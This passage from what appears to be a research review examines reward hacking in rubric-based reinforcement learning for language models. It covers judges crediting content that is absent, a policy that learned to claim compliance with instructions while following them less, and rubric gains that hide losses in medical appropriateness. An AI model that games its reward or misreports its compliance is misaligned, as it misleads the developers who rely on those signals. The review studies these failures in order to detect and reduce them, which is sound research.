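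None of these studies compares a long constitution with a rubric for every prompt. The closest evidence comes from the OnlineRubrics experiment, where adding the same general requirements to every rubric had mixed results.

Developers can also use a general document to produce guidance for each example. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, then reviewed the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in the prompt and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misaligned behaviour as much as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19 times as high, at 19%. The experiment didn't include answers that Claude had rewritten without the constitution,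 so some of that difference may come from writing a second draft.

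## When does a written specification make learning worse?

Suppose a policy trained with the headache rubric writes, "Frequent painkiller use can play a part." A careless judge might award the two points for asking how often the person takes painkillers, even though the response doesn't ask. A better judge would withhold those points. But suppose the policy does ask, on the third page of an answer that also meets every other criterion. Even the better judge would be right to give that answer full marks, though the person may stop reading before reaching the question.

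### Credit that the response hasn't earned

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, measured these two problems separately. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one copy's responses and a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the other's. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the responses on the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On responses from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

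Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The judge might newly credit a response about headaches with listing warning signs (four points) and asking about painkillers (two points). If no panel judge could find the question about painkillers, the rate would be 2/6, or 33%.

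| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was for criteria that the panel thought the responses didn't meet. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with this judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only the training reward wouldn't have known when to stop. The panel can be wrong too, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. Each setting had only one training run.

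The researchers classified 53,447 undeserved awards. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited the response with something it hadn't stated, as with the sentence about painkillers. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something related but less specific. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

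They also found a warning sign that needs no other judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and developers compare how probable it finds them with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is −0.22. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy already writes as it would with the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

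### Checking for evidence

*MetaRubric* calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit". In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines vary, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion but keep general statements on the subject. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still credited the criterion in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, respectively. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, they credited it in 93.1% and 95.0%. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but the judges clearly missed many of the deletions.

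One such error can reverse an update. In the first headache example, response C suggests only a diary and has an advantage of −0.2. If the judge wrongly credits it with asking about painkillers, its reward rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and its advantage to +0.1, so training makes response C more likely.

*MetaRubric* therefore has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for every criterion:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

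Satisfaction is the usual judgement of whether the response meets the criterion. Coverage measures whether the response contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. If the judge gives response C a satisfaction score of 1 but finds no question about painkillers, coverage is 0 and so is the credit. A response that states the wrong sample size for a study has full coverage but fails on satisfaction. Unsupported claims elsewhere in a response also cap its total reward, and an irrelevant, incoherent or long-winded response can lose up to half of the remaining reward.

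Two further checks make generic answers earn less reward. Each training prompt has a twin that differs in one important fact, such as the patient's age, and has a rubric to match. On most of the tasks, a small model also sees only the policy's response and answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the response should contain. The policy earns an extra reward when the small model can find the answers.

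On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical abstracts, Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% after ordinary GRPO and 78.4% with *MetaRubric*. For a small Gemma model, the scores were 51.6% and 72.0%. But Dr. GRPO, an existing variant of GRPO, reached 76.6% and 70.8% on the two models, so much of the gain doesn't require *MetaRubric*. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on a hard version of HealthBench and 2.6 on a dental X-ray test. Stopping the method from revising the rubric's wording and weights lowered those scores by 3.2 and 4.4 points. All these results come from single runs.

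A program can check the evidence for some criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a judge called ReVeR that can run Python to count words or look for forbidden terms. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and compared ReVeR with two rubric-based judges that only read the responses, two at a time. The table shows how the policies answered the 541 prompts in IFEval and how they scored on IFEval's strictest measure and on Arena-Hard.

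| Reward | Ends with a summary or self-assessment | Explicitly claims to comply | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10 | 1 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 17 | 1 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 133 | 56 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| ReVeR, two versions | 23 at most | 2 at most | 76.0 for both | 52.5 and 56.0 |

With Rubric-ARM-8B as the reward, the policy learned to write claims that it had followed the instructions while following them less often. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after adjusting for style. Rubric-ARM-8B was the more accurate of the two reading judges on standard tests, so those tests didn't predict the problem. The problem appeared only under GRPO, where the policy could keep adapting to the judge. When Liu and Wang instead used the same judge to choose pairs for DPO, the policy's IFEval score rose to 73.9.

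In one example, the prompt requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted the p's with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM-8B preferred the response with 13 every time.

### Meeting the rubric without answering better

A program can't check whether an answer about headaches is too long for a worried person to use. In the Scale AI study, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong medical judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared their responses using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

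Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality. In medicine, the loss was 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, the losses were 0.31 and 1.65.

The rubrics themselves may explain what remained. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something. Another 8.6% went to criteria that require a judge to check whether a claim is true or that something is absent. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met in the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's author can list what an answer about headaches should include, but can't list every way it might ramble or mislead. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with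 a different balance of criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the points. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage, the figure most papers report, is the score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other advice. Averaged over three runs, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. RuscaRL, the scaffolding method, reduced appropriateness about as much. The HealthBench gains in earlier experiments could therefore hide a similar loss.

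The problem was present in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as it changed when an answer was paraphrased without altering its meaning.

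Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose we group the headache criteria like this:

- Urgent risks (9 points): lists the warning signs (4) and doesn't name one cause as certain (5)
- Follow-up (6 points): advises an appointment (3), asks about painkillers (2) and suggests a diary (1)

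Suppose one response lists only the warning signs, and another covers the whole follow-up group but leaves out the warning signs. Under the original rubric, the first response gets 0.4 and the second 0.6. With grouping, they get 9/15 and 6/15, so the order reverses. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care". A response that meets the clause loses all of that group's points, whatever else it contains.

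| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric, which groups the same criteria, recovered about a third. Giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single score worked as well without any grouping. Both methods left the policy far below its starting point. ProRubric still adds points across groups, and its policy wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, up from 3,000 before training. Fine-tuning the original model on example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

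Grouping could also discourage rare strategies. In the headache example, a response that asks about painkillers but leaves out the diary gets no points for asking. A version of ProRubric with partial credit within each group did almost as well, at 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, so developers may be able to avoid this problem.

The effect also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there as well.

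Rubrics don't always lead to longer answers either. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts and expert criteria for following instructions. Responses to the test prompts became 33% shorter during training, while the number with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two responses, then gave them rubrics written by the models the judges were trained from. In the test pairs, the worse response was the more polished one. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference to accuracy, but rubric quality made a large difference in 300 pairs for which GPT-5 had rated several rubrics.

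| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they separated the better response from the worse one, so part of the difference follows from how Kawabata and Sugawara defined quality. But stronger judges can lose accuracy too. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which rubrics generated without special care reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

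Some rubrics leave out something important. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which would get full marks from a rubric that checks only the name. Other rubrics include requirements that weren't part of the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls these "phantom criteria" when a model adds them, and an agent loses points for not meeting them. Rubrics can also weight requirements badly, even when experts write them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

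Yang and colleagues look for omissions in a rubric before training. One model writes a bad response that should still get full marks, a second confirms that the defect is real, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the preferred response in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best existing method. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

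Kawabata and Sugawara instead teach the judge to reject bad rubrics. For each pair of responses, a model writes 16 rubrics. The method keeps the most helpful one, which moves the judge furthest towards the right answer, and the most misleading one, which moves it furthest towards the wrong answer. The rubric writer is trained to prefer the helpful rubric, and the judge is trained to tell the two apart. Later, the judge ignores any rubric it classifies as misleading. Compared with judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics, average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3-8B. With rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model, Tulu3-8B reached 70.4%.

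Rubrics can become better at identifying preferred responses but less like the rubrics experts write. When Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further to improve its accuracy at identifying preferred responses, the average rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts its agreement with expert rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1 out of 100. General qualities such as accuracy often replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

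### Do rubrics make responses more alike?

None of these reward-hacking studies reports how varied the policy's responses were. The closest evidence comes from the scaffolding experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, but neither study included a policy trained on holistic scores from the same judge. They therefore can't show whether written criteria reduce variety more than an unstated standard does, and no other published measurement seems to show this either.

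In Liu and Wang's experiment, the policy's responses became more alike in how they ended. After training, about a quarter ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 2% before. But training with Rubric-RM-8B, which also uses rubrics, barely increased these endings, so the cause was probably a weakness in one judge.

### The case for leaving some things unwritten

Once a quality becomes a criterion, the policy can earn points for a superficial version of it. If the criterion is "shows concern for the person", the policy might learn to start every reply about headaches with the same sympathetic opening. Someone comparing two whole answers can judge such qualities without defining them, which is partly why Bai and colleagues left helpfulness undefined. When the panel judged without a rubric, it found losses that the rubrics had missed, which gives this approach some support.

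However, unwritten standards can differ widely between judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers without a rubric. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model's answers to the rubric-trained model's in 90% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. A developer relying on either judge would have had no written criteria for working out what the two judges disagreed about.

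Hybrid rewards combine a rubric score with a holistic score. Weng and colleagues reduce the holistic score's weight to zero by the end of training, which may remove the safeguard when the policy has had the most time to find weaknesses in the rubric. In a separate set of medical runs with an additive rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by the end, so the problem can start early and continue.

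In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubrics into broader dimensions of quality and found that some got steadily worse as the total score rose. One of their methods compares responses on each dimension separately, so that a dimension with many criteria doesn't dominate. Another uses overall preferences to find dimensions the rubric leaves out, then adds them. In tests on chat, science and medicine, the second method generally produced better responses than using one reward alone or simply combining several.

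For the headache question, a developer could write down the warning signs and the question about painkillers, and leave tone and proportion to an overall score. That score could still favour flattery or confident prose, so it would need its own checks.

### When has a rubric beaten a plain reward model?

Rubrics help most clearly when a prompt contains requirements that a judge or program can check. In experiments by Viswanathan, Weng and their colleagues, policies trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with the reward model Skywork. Liu and Wang found a similar pattern in judges' choices between responses. On pairs that tested instruction-following, the rubric-based judge ReVeR was right up to 83.3% of the time, compared with 60.2% for RRM-32B, a much larger judge that reasons before choosing but has no rubric. On ordinary chat pairs, however, RRM-32B reached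 94.7% and ReVeR 85.4%.

Exact checks can also make a rubric worth adding to a verifiable reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using criteria for intermediate facts as well as the final answer. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares them. A response that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the rest. Across three training sets, average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a check of the final answer alone. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the version of the model that scored best on those same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably a little too high.

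Without exact checks, a rubric's value depends more on how well it suits the judge. Kawabata and Sugawara used their judge to train policies with DPO. These policies had length-adjusted win rates of 25.0% and 40.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% and 38.2% for policies trained with a judge that reasoned without rubrics. Rubrics may also help most when a judge is unsure. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 75.6% to 82.3%. The largest gain was on the "Ties" subset, from 56.9% to 82.4%, while accuracy on maths and on staying focused rose by less than one percentage point.

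Plain reward models have done as well or better elsewhere. Skywork, one such model, beat checklists on AlpacaEval and at recognising the safer of two responses. On writing, it slightly beat a rubric used alone.

Additive rubrics for medical advice did worst on physicians' held-out criteria, where training with them made the policy worse. The experiment didn't include a plain reward model, so we don't know whether one would have avoided the decline.
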